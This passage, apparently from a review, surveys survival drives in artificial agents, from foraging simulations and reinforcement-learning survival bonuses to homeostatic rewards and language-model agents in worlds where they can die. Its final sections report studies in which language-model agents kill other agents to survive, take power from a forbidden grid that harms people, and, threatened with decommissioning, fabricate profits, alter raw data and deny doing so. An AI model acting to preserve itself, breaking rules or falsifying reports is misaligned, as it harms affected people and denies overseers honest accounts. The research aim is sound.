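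The estimated benefit of feeding is biased upward. An infant that dies early has had little time to receive food, so fed infants would live longer on average even if the food did nothing. This bias is probably larger where more infants die, which is also where the estimated benefit was highest. The estimated benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in feeding (on a logarithmic scale) and an eighth of the variation in favouritism.

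Two further tests are more convincing. The link between benefit and feeding became much weaker when newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents, and weakened less when agents could no longer see which infants were their own. Staying close to relatives therefore mattered more than recognising them, because an agent that feeds whoever is beside it will often feed its own child.

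The agents received no reward for feeding others, and doing so didn't help them survive. But Taylor-Davies and colleagues had given them the ability to feed others and predicted when they would use it, so the behaviour wasn't unintended.

### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied competition for food between agents with no survival drive. In their Gathering game, two agents earned a reward for each apple they collected and couldn't starve. The apples regrew after a fixed delay. Each agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival for a while. Hitting a rival earned no reward.

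The agents still learned to attack when apples regrew slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time. They attacked less when apples were plentiful or the rival soon returned. This is probably because an attacker gets more apples while its rival is away. This benefit comes later, so agents that give more weight to future rewards should attack more, and Leibo and colleagues found that they did. When apples regrew very quickly, even these agents didn't learn to attack, because one agent couldn't have collected all the apples.

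Agents with larger networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In their other game, where two wolves earned more by hunting together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative. In both games, larger networks helped the agents learn the harder behaviour. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) includes Gathering in its tests of strategies written by language models.

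Apples in Gathering always come back. In the harvesting game of Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, twelve agents could use up the supply. An apple's chance of regrowing in each step depended on how many others were close by:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
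| More than 4 | 10% |

The game restarted with a full supply of apples every 1,000 steps, and the agents' behaviour passed through three stages over thousands of these episodes. At first they wandered at random, and apples stayed plentiful. They soon stopped using their beam because it brought no benefit.

By about episode 900, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode, which left all of them worse off. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

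At about episode 1,500, the agents began to attack one another with a beam. A hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time and the apples could recover. The total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents continued to exhaust the apples much earlier, which supports this explanation. The agents hadn't agreed to share or learned to hold back for the good of the group, although an agent alone on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably.

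Attacking could also create territories. When only one of the twelve agents had a beam, it drove the others out of one area and kept a healthy supply of apples there, while the others depleted the rest of the map. When all twelve had beams, walled areas with a single entrance made the harvest less equal, because an agent that learned early to guard an entrance could keep the apples inside for itself.

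The restarts gave Perolat's agents thousands of chances to recover from overharvesting. Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024), in *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, gave agents only one life. Each agent used two units of energy per step and could take up to five from a shared pasture, which started with 500 units per agent and grew by 0.5% per step. The pasture therefore grew by 2.5 units per agent at first, so an agent that took only what it needed could live indefinitely. If a lone agent took five units every step, the stock after *t* steps would be

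*R* = 1,000 − 500 × 1.005ᵗ

This reaches zero after about 140 steps. The agent starts with 100 units and saves three more per step until then, so its reserves keep it alive until about step 400.

The reward was the logarithm of the agent's energy, so more energy always meant more reward. Most agents learned to take as much as they could, emptied the pasture and died. With one learning method, 16% of lone agents lasted all 1,000 steps because they had failed to learn the greedy strategy. Access to the last 25 observations helped many lone agents take less as the stock fell. It helped groups of ten much less, and with one method agents lasted the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs.

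Payne's agents could only change how much food they took. Unlike Perolat's agents, they couldn't exclude competitors, which may be one reason the groups didn't recover.

### Neural MMO

In *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), a simulation modelled on online role-playing games, agents earned one point for every step they survived, so staying alive was itself the goal. Each agent began with 32 units each of food and water and lost one of each per step. When either ran out, its health began to fall. An agent that found neither food nor water would die after about 37 steps.

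Water never ran out, but a forest cell supplied five units of food and then took 40 steps on average to regrow. An agent used 40 units in that time, so it needed about eight forest cells to itself. A lone agent could find these easily, but with more agents, nearby forest ran out and they had to travel.

Suarez and colleagues found that agents trained in larger populations explored more of a fixed map. They also trained up to eight "species", each with its own network, and the species tended to settle in different areas. When they put agents from different experiments into the same world, those trained in larger populations lived longer. This is good evidence that competition improved the agents' skills. The evidence for separate territories comes mainly from maps of where each species went, and the pattern was less clear when the agents could fight.

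Agents could get food by attacking others, whereas in Gathering an attack only removed a competitor. Each point of damage transferred a unit of food and a unit of water to the attacker, and the strongest attack could kill a healthy agent at once. Agents learned to keep their distance and to attack when a target came to the edge of their range.

Suarez and colleagues made newborn agents immune to attack for their first 15 steps, a rule they borrowed from human online games to prevent "spawn killing". Newborns would otherwise have been attractive targets, since each arrived with food and water that no other agent had provided. Because of this rule, the experiments don't show whether agents would have attacked newborns to exploit that supply.

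Later versions changed the goal. In *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023), agents score points by completing tasks. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that they still have to find food and water to survive. Survival is now a means to an end, as recharging was for the Lausanne robot.

### JaxLife and the search for lasting novelty

Suarez and colleagues argue that competition can only magnify the complexity that a world already allows. In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to build a world with no obvious limit on complexity. Agents evolved under energy rules like Hamon's, but they could also change the fertility of the land and send messages to program robots, which used no energy. Lu and colleagues proved that the robots could carry out any computation on an unlimited map, and programmed some by hand to fertilise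 land or carry agents.

The evolved agents achieved much less. In a run of 65,536 steps with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began to travel along diagonal stripes of fertile land, and some robots followed the same stripes and made them more productive. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the main stripe, which Lu and colleagues call a bridge, collapsed. With 256 agents, the population repeatedly boomed and declined sharply as it exhausted its main food source.

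Lu and colleagues call this rudimentary agriculture and tool use. The agents and robots did change the land, but the main evidence that the robots were important is timing, since they fertilised most while the bridge existed. A run without robots would show whether the agents could have built it alone. Lu and colleagues also warn that results vary greatly with the starting conditions.

Neither JaxLife nor Hamon's ecology produced novelty that kept building on itself. In Hamon's main run, life expectancy rose and then levelled off, and the mix of travellers and foragers changed little afterwards. These runs were short compared with natural evolution, so they don't show that such worlds must stagnate.

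*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) suggests one reason for levelling off. In its mathematical model, which has no rules for survival, growth continues only while the range of possible improvements keeps expanding. Hamon's agents had one kind of food and could only move or stay still, so they may have run out of useful things to discover. That explanation fits JaxLife less well, because its robots offered a vast range of possibilities and the agents used very few of them. A survival drive gave the agents a reason to explore the rest only if a first, simple use of a robot already brought in more energy.

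*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) also applies the minimal criterion to language models, evolving models and tasks together. One filter removes models that produce gibberish, and another removes tasks that no model can solve, much as Brant and Stanley's rules eliminated impossible mazes. The models have no energy to maintain and don't need to keep themselves running, so the method uses a minimal criterion without a survival drive.

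## Reinforcement learning agents rewarded for staying alive

Agents in Neural MMO earned a point for every step they survived. Many simulated walking tasks give the same kind of reward, called a survival bonus, along with points for moving forward. Each attempt ends when the walker falls or time runs out. Untrained walkers fall almost at once, so the bonus rewards them for staying up a little longer.

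### Walkers that stand still

In Humanoid, a widely used simulation of a two-legged body, the bonus is 5 points per step. Suppose walking earns another 2 points per step (a made-up figure) and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Steps before the episode ends | Score with the bonus | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Walks badly and falls | 100 | 700 | 200 |
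| Walks well | 1,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

Walking well scores highest with or without the survival bonus. But an agent that can already stand has to walk badly before it can walk well, and with the bonus, it loses most of the 5,000 points it would get for standing still. A clumsy walker would have to stay up for 715 steps to outscore an agent that stands still. Without the bonus, even a few steps forward score more than standing.

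In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used a method that makes small random changes to a controller and shifts it towards the changes that raise the reward. It produced walkers that stood still for a thousand steps. They also pointed out that the bonus for staying alive made published results hard to interpret. Other groups had measured how quickly an agent reached a score of 2,500 or 5,280 on Humanoid, but a body that never takes a step scores almost 5,000, and it can pass 5,000 by falling forward at the end.

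Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus during training, and their best Humanoid controllers then averaged over 11,500 points under the usual scoring. Some runs produced gaits nobody had specified, such as hopping on one leg or walking backwards. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) describes agents standing still in a later version of Humanoid too, and the same fix. Floreano and Mondada had earlier avoided a similar problem by giving their robot no points while it was on the charger.

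Removing the survival bonus doesn't always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. It used a different learning method and left the bonus out of the final test scores. A bonus of 1 worked much better than 0 or 5. With 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward. With 0, it fell forward, because a basic walking gait was too hard to discover without some reward for staying up.

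### Agents that end the episode early

The walker that fell forward gained a little forward motion but lost the rest of its episode. The incentive to stop early is stronger when each step loses the agent points, as in tasks where the designer wants it to hurry. Suppose a goal is worth 50 points and is 80 steps away, and each step subtracts 1 point. Reaching the goal gives a total of −30. Falling over on the first step gives −1, so a well-trained agent will fall over. *Learning to Locomote* changed only the bonus and added no step penalty, so its falling walker is similar to this case but not an exact example.

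Both problems come from treating the end of an episode as worth zero. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, as Wawerla and Vaughan did for work that loses value with time. If an agent earns *r* on every step forever, its discounted total is *r*/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step totals 100 if the agent never dies, so dying immediately loses it 100 points. If each step instead carries a penalty of 1, the agent avoids a loss of 100 points by dying. The designer may have meant the points only as encouragement or as a reason to hurry, but their sign also determines whether the agent has a reason to stay alive.

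### Survival bonuses that nobody intended

A designer can add a survival bonus without noticing. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a hand-written reward. One common method trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability *D* that a move came from the expert. The agent earns more reward the more its moves look like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that the usual formulas for this reward also affect whether the agent gains by prolonging its episode or by ending it early.

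One reward formula is −ln(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is never negative. When an agent imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can't tell the two apart, so *D* is 0.5 and each step earns 0.69. A poor imitation with *D* at 0.1 still earns 0.11 per step, so a poor imitator can score higher than a perfect one by not finishing the task. If the expert finishes in 20 steps, a perfect copy earns about 14 points, while a poor imitator that wanders for 200 steps earns about 21.

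The other formula is ln *D*, which is never positive. A perfect imitation earns −0.69 per step and a poor one earns −2.30. On a task where the expert stays upright for 1,000 steps, a perfect copy scores about −693, while a poor imitator that falls after ten steps scores about −23. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that the first formula had worked well on tasks that need a survival bonus, and that an agent trained with the second cannot learn such a bonus. Some apparent success at imitation may therefore have come from a formula that happened to suit the task.

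A better discriminator wouldn't solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal one that gives a fixed reward *R* for each move that matches the expert's and nothing for any other. Suppose the expert reaches a goal in five moves. With γ at 0.99, an agent that copies all five earns about 4.9*R*. An agent that makes one correct move, steps back for no reward and repeats this forever earns about 50*R*.

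Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the "absorbing state", which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. Because the reward depends on resemblance to the expert, being finished is rewarded if the expert's recordings end with a completed task, and having fallen gets little reward if the expert never falls. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that this turns a task with an end into one without, and that someone has to add the extra states to each simulation.

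An agent may put off finishing its task because its reward formula contains a logarithm that is always positive, so each extra step adds reward. This behavior can look like instrumental self-preservation, so an investigator should check the reward formula before concluding that the agent has worked out the value of staying in operation, as in Omohundro's argument.

### Rewarding a return to balance

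A fixed bonus is the same for an agent in perfect condition and one that is about to starve. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a reward that depends on the state of the body. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, they treat an animal's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar. The drive *D* (not the discriminator's estimate above) is the distance from that point to the desired set point, and the reward is how much an action reduces it:

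*r* = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

where β is a constant that sets the scale. Suppose the set point for energy is 100, the drive is the squared distance from it, and β is 1. The table compares this with a reward of one point per unit eaten.

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Homeostatic reward | Reward per unit eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | +1,200 | +20 |
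| 80 | 100 | 400 | 0 | +400 | +20 |
| 95 | 115 | 25 | 225 | −200 | +20 |

When an agent's reward depends on how much it needs food, the same meal earns a large reward if the agent is hungry, a smaller one if it is nearly full, and a negative one if it doesn't need the food. An agent rewarded for each unit eaten would keep eating in all three states.

An agent also can't earn points by starving itself and then eating. Going from 100 down to 60 costs 1,600 points, exactly what it earns by going back up. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable, and adding up the discounted rewards shows why. With β at 1, the total is

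*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change *D*₀, its drive at the start, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives small.

Basing the reward on the change in drive matters because penalizing the agent for its full drive on every step can make dying score better than surviving. Suppose drive is the squared distance from a set point, and an agent can't get closer than 10 units to that point and dies if it drifts 20 units away. Under the per-step penalty, living for 1,000 steps at a distance of 10 would lose the agent 100,000 points, while drifting to its death over ten steps would lose it about 2,500. If the reward is the change in drive, staying put loses nothing and dying loses 300. (These totals ignore discounting.) This may be one reason why Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*,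 found that rewards based on the difference in drive performed best.

The theory has an obvious difficulty as an account of real animals. When the journal eLife reviewed it, a participant in the discussion pointed out that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. Keramati and others later modelled cocaine addiction as a disorder of the same system, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses work that links the loss of pleasure in depression to distortions of the drive. These explanations are reasonable, but a theory that attributes every exception to a distorted drive becomes hard to refute. This matters less for an artificial agent, because its designer chooses the set point and can read it.

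### Behaviour learned from homeostasis alone

Early experiments with homeostatic reward used small problems with few choices. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues have studied how much behaviour an agent can learn from this reward alone, without extra rewards for walking, exploring or finding food. In their 2021 work, the agent developed adaptive behaviour from low-level motor control, so it had to learn how to move its body as well as where to go. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, extended the approach to agents with complex sensory input and continuous control of their movements. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to eating habits over longer periods.

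The designers reward the agent only for the state of its body. It gets no reward for moving towards food until it eats, so any skill for reaching food is a means to eating. The designers hoped that useful skills would appear, so the behaviours are not unintended.

Staying alive is harder for an agent with several needs. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) placed agents on a grid where each resource was concentrated around its own peak. An agent could see only its own internal levels and the three-by-three patch around it. If it stayed at one peak, it could restore one level while the others ran down. The same conflict killed the dithering robot that had separate sources of food and water. Agents did better when they had separate modules for separate needs.

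*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that an agent can keep acquiring behaviours from bodily information and motivation alone. This learning is limited in principle, because an agent that can hold every bodily variable at its set point has no more reward to gain. It has a reason to learn something new only if the world keeps disturbing those variables in ways that its existing skills can't handle.

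### Agents that share food

Homeostatic reward gives an agent no reason to care about anyone else's condition. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested what would make such agents share food. Their simplest experiment imitates one in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and on each step it either eats or passes food to a Partner that cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of falling to low on each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

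Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- The Possessor knows and regulates only its own energy.
- It can also observe the Partner's energy ("cognitive empathy").
- It can't observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counts as its own ("affective empathy").
- It can observe the Partner's energy, and half of the Partner's drive counts as its own.

In the last two conditions the Possessor's drive is therefore

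*D* = *D*ₚₒₛₛₑₛₛₒᵣ + 0.5*D*ₚₐᵣₜₙₑᵣ

Each condition had 20 trained agents. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, even when it could observe the Partner's energy, and episodes stayed short. With coupling, it kept both agents alive for long periods. A coupled Possessor that couldn't observe the Partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while one that could observe it passed food mainly when that energy was low.

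The rewards explain this pattern. In this experiment, low energy produces a drive of about 3.00 and high energy about 0.05. Feeding a hungry Partner lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, and half of this, 1.47, is added to a coupled Possessor's reward. A Possessor with high energy that doesn't eat on that step has a 10% risk of losing 2.94, an average loss of 0.29. An uncoupled Possessor faces the same risk for no gain. Observing that the Partner is hungry changes neither the gain nor the risk.

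The uncoupled result is more surprising because the Partner's death also ended the Possessor's episode. If the Partner began with high energy and never ate, this happened after about 20 steps on average, out of a possible 2,000. But the Possessor lost little reward when an episode ended early, because an agent that stays at high energy gets a homeostatic reward of zero on every step. A fixed bonus for each step survived would probably have taught it to share for selfish reasons, since it would have lost nearly 2,000 steps of bonus when the Partner died.

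The result also held in two more demanding worlds, again with 20 runs per condition. The second world was a row of five cells, where the Possessor had to collect food at one end and carry it to a Partner stuck at the other. Each agent lost 0.003 units of energy per step and gained 0.1 from a meal, so each needed to eat about every 33 steps. In the third world, both agents could move around a field and feed each other. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 couldn't move, and random accidents reduced a healthy agent to that level about once every 2,000 steps. It would then reach the fatal level of −1 in about 300 steps unless the other agent brought it a meal, which added 0.3.

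The designers call such agents vulnerable because depletion makes it harder for them to look after themselves. Either agent might need rescuing in the third world, so helping could in principle have benefited the helper later, but uncoupled agents didn't learn to help there either. In one sequence from the coupled condition, an agent collected a food pellet, returned to its immobile partner and fed it until it could move again.

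This is good evidence that observing need isn't enough in these worlds, but agents can also come to share without coupling. The Lausanne robots and the agents studied by Taylor-Davies and colleagues evolved to feed others because they shared genes with them. Yoshida and Man also wrote the Partner's condition into the reward, so the sharing was close to what they had specified. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the agent has a harder task because it must learn to infer a partner's condition from outward expressions. Helping developed as agents got better at reading these expressions.

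### Benchmarks for having enough

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, tested whether agents can stop when they have enough. Pihlakas placed agents on a five-by-five grid with food, water, dangers or other agents. In the homeostatic tasks, an agent lost points for having too little or too much. Pihlakas trained standard learning algorithms for about a million steps, tested them on new layouts for 100 episodes of 400 steps, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The table shows average scores for several tasks. For DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, it shows the range across three network designs.

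| Task | Random moves | DQN | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.86 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, within a target range | −90.75 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each within a range | −181.76 | −184.37 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food that regrows more slowly when scarce | 9.04 | 1.03 to 1.91 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
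| Two agents sharing one food tile | −87.45 | −87.34 to −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN was almost perfect when more food was always better, but no better than random when it had to stay within a range. Hand-written rules did stay within range, so the task was possible. When food regrew, random agents did best because they were slow to find it, which gave it time to spread over the map.

The contrast with Yoshida's results suggests that the form of the reward matters. Pihlakas's agents lost points whenever they were out of range, even on steps that improved their condition, whereas Yoshida's earned points for any improvement. Training DQN on the same grid with a reward for the change in drive would test this. The total scores don't show whether an agent overate or starved. The scores for GPT-4o mini, a small language model, are weaker evidence because Pihlakas gave it only one trial per task.

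*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and tested language models on the numbers alone. At each step, GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku read the current levels, the rewards and the full history, then chose how much to consume. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. Nothing could die in these tests and the models were not trained on the rewards, so the results show whether a model can follow a homeostatic goal, but not how a trained survival drive would affect it.

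Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep near a target. Its level changed at random by between −5 and +3 per step, so a model had to add about one unit per step on average to keep it steady. The models earned one point per unit consumed. When the level was more than ten units from the target, they lost ten points for each unit of distance.

With two independent quantities, some runs went badly wrong. GPT-4o mini once kept both near their targets for 41 steps, then went on adding to the second until it was 227 above target at the end. In the most extreme published run, it kept the first quantity within about ten units of its target but consumed more and more of the second:

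| Step | Amount added to the second quantity | Distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 33 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At step 99, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for the excess. It was shown these numbers, so the run can't be a clever way of collecting reward. The model also continued to regulate the first quantity, so it wasn't simply confused about everything.

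Some failures were milder. Claude 3.5 Haiku added only 0 or 7 for long stretches of one run. In a task with regrowing potatoes, GPT-4o mini repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the field was full. It could have taken 5 every time without reducing the supply, according to the published growth formula.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a tendency for models to copy their own recent actions and a tendency to fall back on maximising. The steadily rising amounts in the table fit the copying explanation well, because a model that continues the pattern 20, 25, 30 will next add 35, whatever the level is. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives this explanation some indirect support. In a simulated stock-trading task, recent language-model agents held to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it if their context contained the actions of weaker agents that had already drifted.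 A more direct test would be to repeat *BioBlue* without the history, which the task doesn't require.

Runaway consumption is clear in individual runs, but there is little evidence of how common it is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected failures and give no failure rates, although they have published the logs. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

### Hoarding and competition

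A reward for every unit eaten encourages an agent to take all it can, and a set point removes that incentive. Most of the agents that Payne and colleagues released on a shared pasture stripped it of grass because their reward kept rising with their reserves. If each agent had had a set point at its starting level of energy, it would have taken only what it used, and the grass would have lasted.

A set point discourages excess only in the variable it regulates. If that variable is the energy inside an agent's body, food stored outside the body doesn't count as excess, and an agent that expects shortages has a good reason to store it. A designer who wants to prevent this has to limit the stored food as well.

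A set point also doesn't determine who gets food when there isn't enough. With a set point of 100 and squared distance, a 20-unit meal is worth 1,200 points to an agent at 60 and 2,000 to one at 40. When food is scarce, each agent therefore gains more by taking it or driving a competitor away, even though neither is rewarded for exceeding the set point. Pihlakas's single food tile creates this conflict between two agents, much as the charger did in Brussels, and most of the trained agents scored no better there than random ones.

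Coupling leads an agent to give food away only when its partner's need is sufficiently greater than its own. Suppose the agent counts half of its partner's drive along with its own, as in Yoshida and Man's experiments. An agent at 80 with a partner at 40 gains 400 points by eating the meal and 1,000 by giving it away, so it gives the meal to its partner. If both are at 60, the agent gains 1,200 by eating and 600 by giving, so it eats.

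## Language-model agents in worlds where they can die

In earlier experiments, selection or reward built the survival drive as the experiment ran. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text before it enters a simulation, and it usually learns nothing lasting there. Before each move, the model reads a prompt in which the experimenter describes the world, then replies with its next action. The world can contain energy and death even if the prompt doesn't make staying alive a goal.

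Prompts differ in how strongly they suggest a goal of survival. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents die when their food runs out, but the prompt contains no advice on how to survive or cooperate. The prompt in *MicroVerse* (2026) all but gives agents the goal, since they learn from it that death is permanent, that the central water supply is deliberately too small for everyone, and that how they survive is up to them.

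### The Sugarscape study

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight language models as agents without giving them a survival goal. The agents lived in a grid of 30 by 30 cells modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for resources. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150, while stepping on an energy source gave an agent 50. An agent died if it ran out of energy. Agents could also send messages, give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy.

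Masumori and Ikegami gave agents running GPT-4o mini plentiful food and turned off sharing and attacking. The agents reproduced so often that the population grew exponentially. The researchers see this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce, but the prompt listed reproduction as an option, and the agents had few others.

Masumori and Ikegami then ran two harsher tests. In the scarcity test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed put would last about 20 steps, and one that killed the other at once would last about 40. The agents could see only the cells around them, so they couldn't know that there was no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori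 and Ikegami repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

In the poison test, an agent had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north. In one version, the path was safe. In the other, the prompt included a warning that the agent had to cross a poison zone and would die soon after entering it.

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but it was probably six, because every rate is a multiple of one sixth and the standard deviations fit that number. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave energy away 0.333 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is exactly what two gifts in one trial and none in the other five would produce. The table gives the percentages as counts out of six.

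| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, called a game | Followed the task, safe path | Followed the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

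### What six trials can support

Six trials give only a rough idea of a model's true attack rate. At the 95% confidence level, a model that attacked in five of six trials could have a true rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. The rate could be as high as 46% for a model that made no attacks in six trials, so the Claude models may attack sometimes.

Some of the differences are probably still real. If GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally aggressive, a gap as large as five attacks to none would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The effect of calling it a game is less certain, because a change as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 8% of the time. In the poison test, a fall from six to two in a single model would occur by chance about 6% of the time, but three models showed exactly this fall, and chance is very unlikely to explain all three.

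The results don't support Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the larger models, never attacked, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### Instinct or role-play

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival habits from their training data. People often write about how to get food, avoid danger and deal with rivals, and a model that learns to predict such writing may pick up the reasoning in it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because it doesn't compare models trained on different kinds of text.

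Another possible cause is the prompt, where agents read that they could "attack and kill" others. In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami tried "attack" and "attack and eliminate" instead and saw similar behaviour, though they give no figures. The word "kill" was therefore probably not responsible, but many other cues remained. Agents read that they would die without energy, saw their age as "steps survived", and had to describe their "thoughts and feelings" before each move.

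A model given no goal has to infer what kind of text to write. A world with energy, death and an attack command looks like a survival story, and a starving character in such a story might well kill. The model can write that character's next move without having any tendency to protect itself.

Role-play and an absorbed drive could both come from human text, but an absorbed drive should appear under many descriptions of the same situation, while role-play should change with the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without a sentence saying it was only playing a game, which fits a drive slightly better. GPT-4o almost stopped attacking when the sentence was included. Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a hint that its aggression had been genuine. The drop fits role-play at least as well, because a player in a friendly game is a different character from someone about to starve.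 A stronger test would keep every rule the same but call energy "points" and death "leaving the board".

The poison test has a different problem, because the task may have been impossible. The three models that always followed the task advanced only about 6.7 cells on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. A model that refused to enter the poison may have judged that it would die before it could collect the treasure. Its refusal could therefore reflect a survival instinct, instrumental self-preservation, or a correct judgment that the task was impossible.

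### Taking far more than survival requires

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) made survival the explicit goal in *Survival at Any Cost?*. Four agents running the same model had to last 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. The researchers warned them in the prompt that this grid powered hospitals and homes and that using it harmed people. In the versions with more power, every agent started with enough to survive without taking more.

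Some of the 11 models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when power was most plentiful. Four agents need at most 52 units for the whole run, but 19.7 uses supply 197. Scarcity increased the rule-breaking, but most of it wasn't needed to stay alive. The excess resembles the runaway consumption in *BioBlue*.

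Mohammadi and Yavari also reduced rule-breaking by adding a short message after each use of the grid, telling the agent that it felt guilty and wanted to put things right. In the scarce version, Qwen's average fell from 31.3 to 6.9, and to 3.9 when the agent's memory recorded the guilt. Similar instructions placed in the prompt from the start reduced the average only to 20.8. With those instructions, some agents planned to break the rule first and make up for it later.

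### The threat of dismissal

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) threatened the model's role instead of a character's life. They had a model prepare a company's annual financial reports and told it that the board would decommission and replace it after consecutive losses. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. They tested four models, with five runs each.

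All four models reported the profitable years correctly. By the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 invented a profit in four of their five runs, and a large Qwen3 model did so in two. They often also overwrote the raw data. When the experimenters later asked about it, all the models except GLM-4.5 denied having changed anything.

The prompt made this fraud easy to think of. A note marked as secret stated that the board would compare the report with the raw data, but that nobody would monitor what the model did to the data. A fake report would therefore need altered data to match it, and the model could alter the data unmonitored.

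The models' written reasoning mentions the threat. In a profitable year, for instance, Qwen3 wrote that it didn't need to alter the data because it would keep its job. But Lu and colleagues don't report any runs with losses but no threat of dismissal, so their results can't show how much of the faking came from the threat and how much from a tendency to give the board the result it wanted.

### Public answers and "inner" answers

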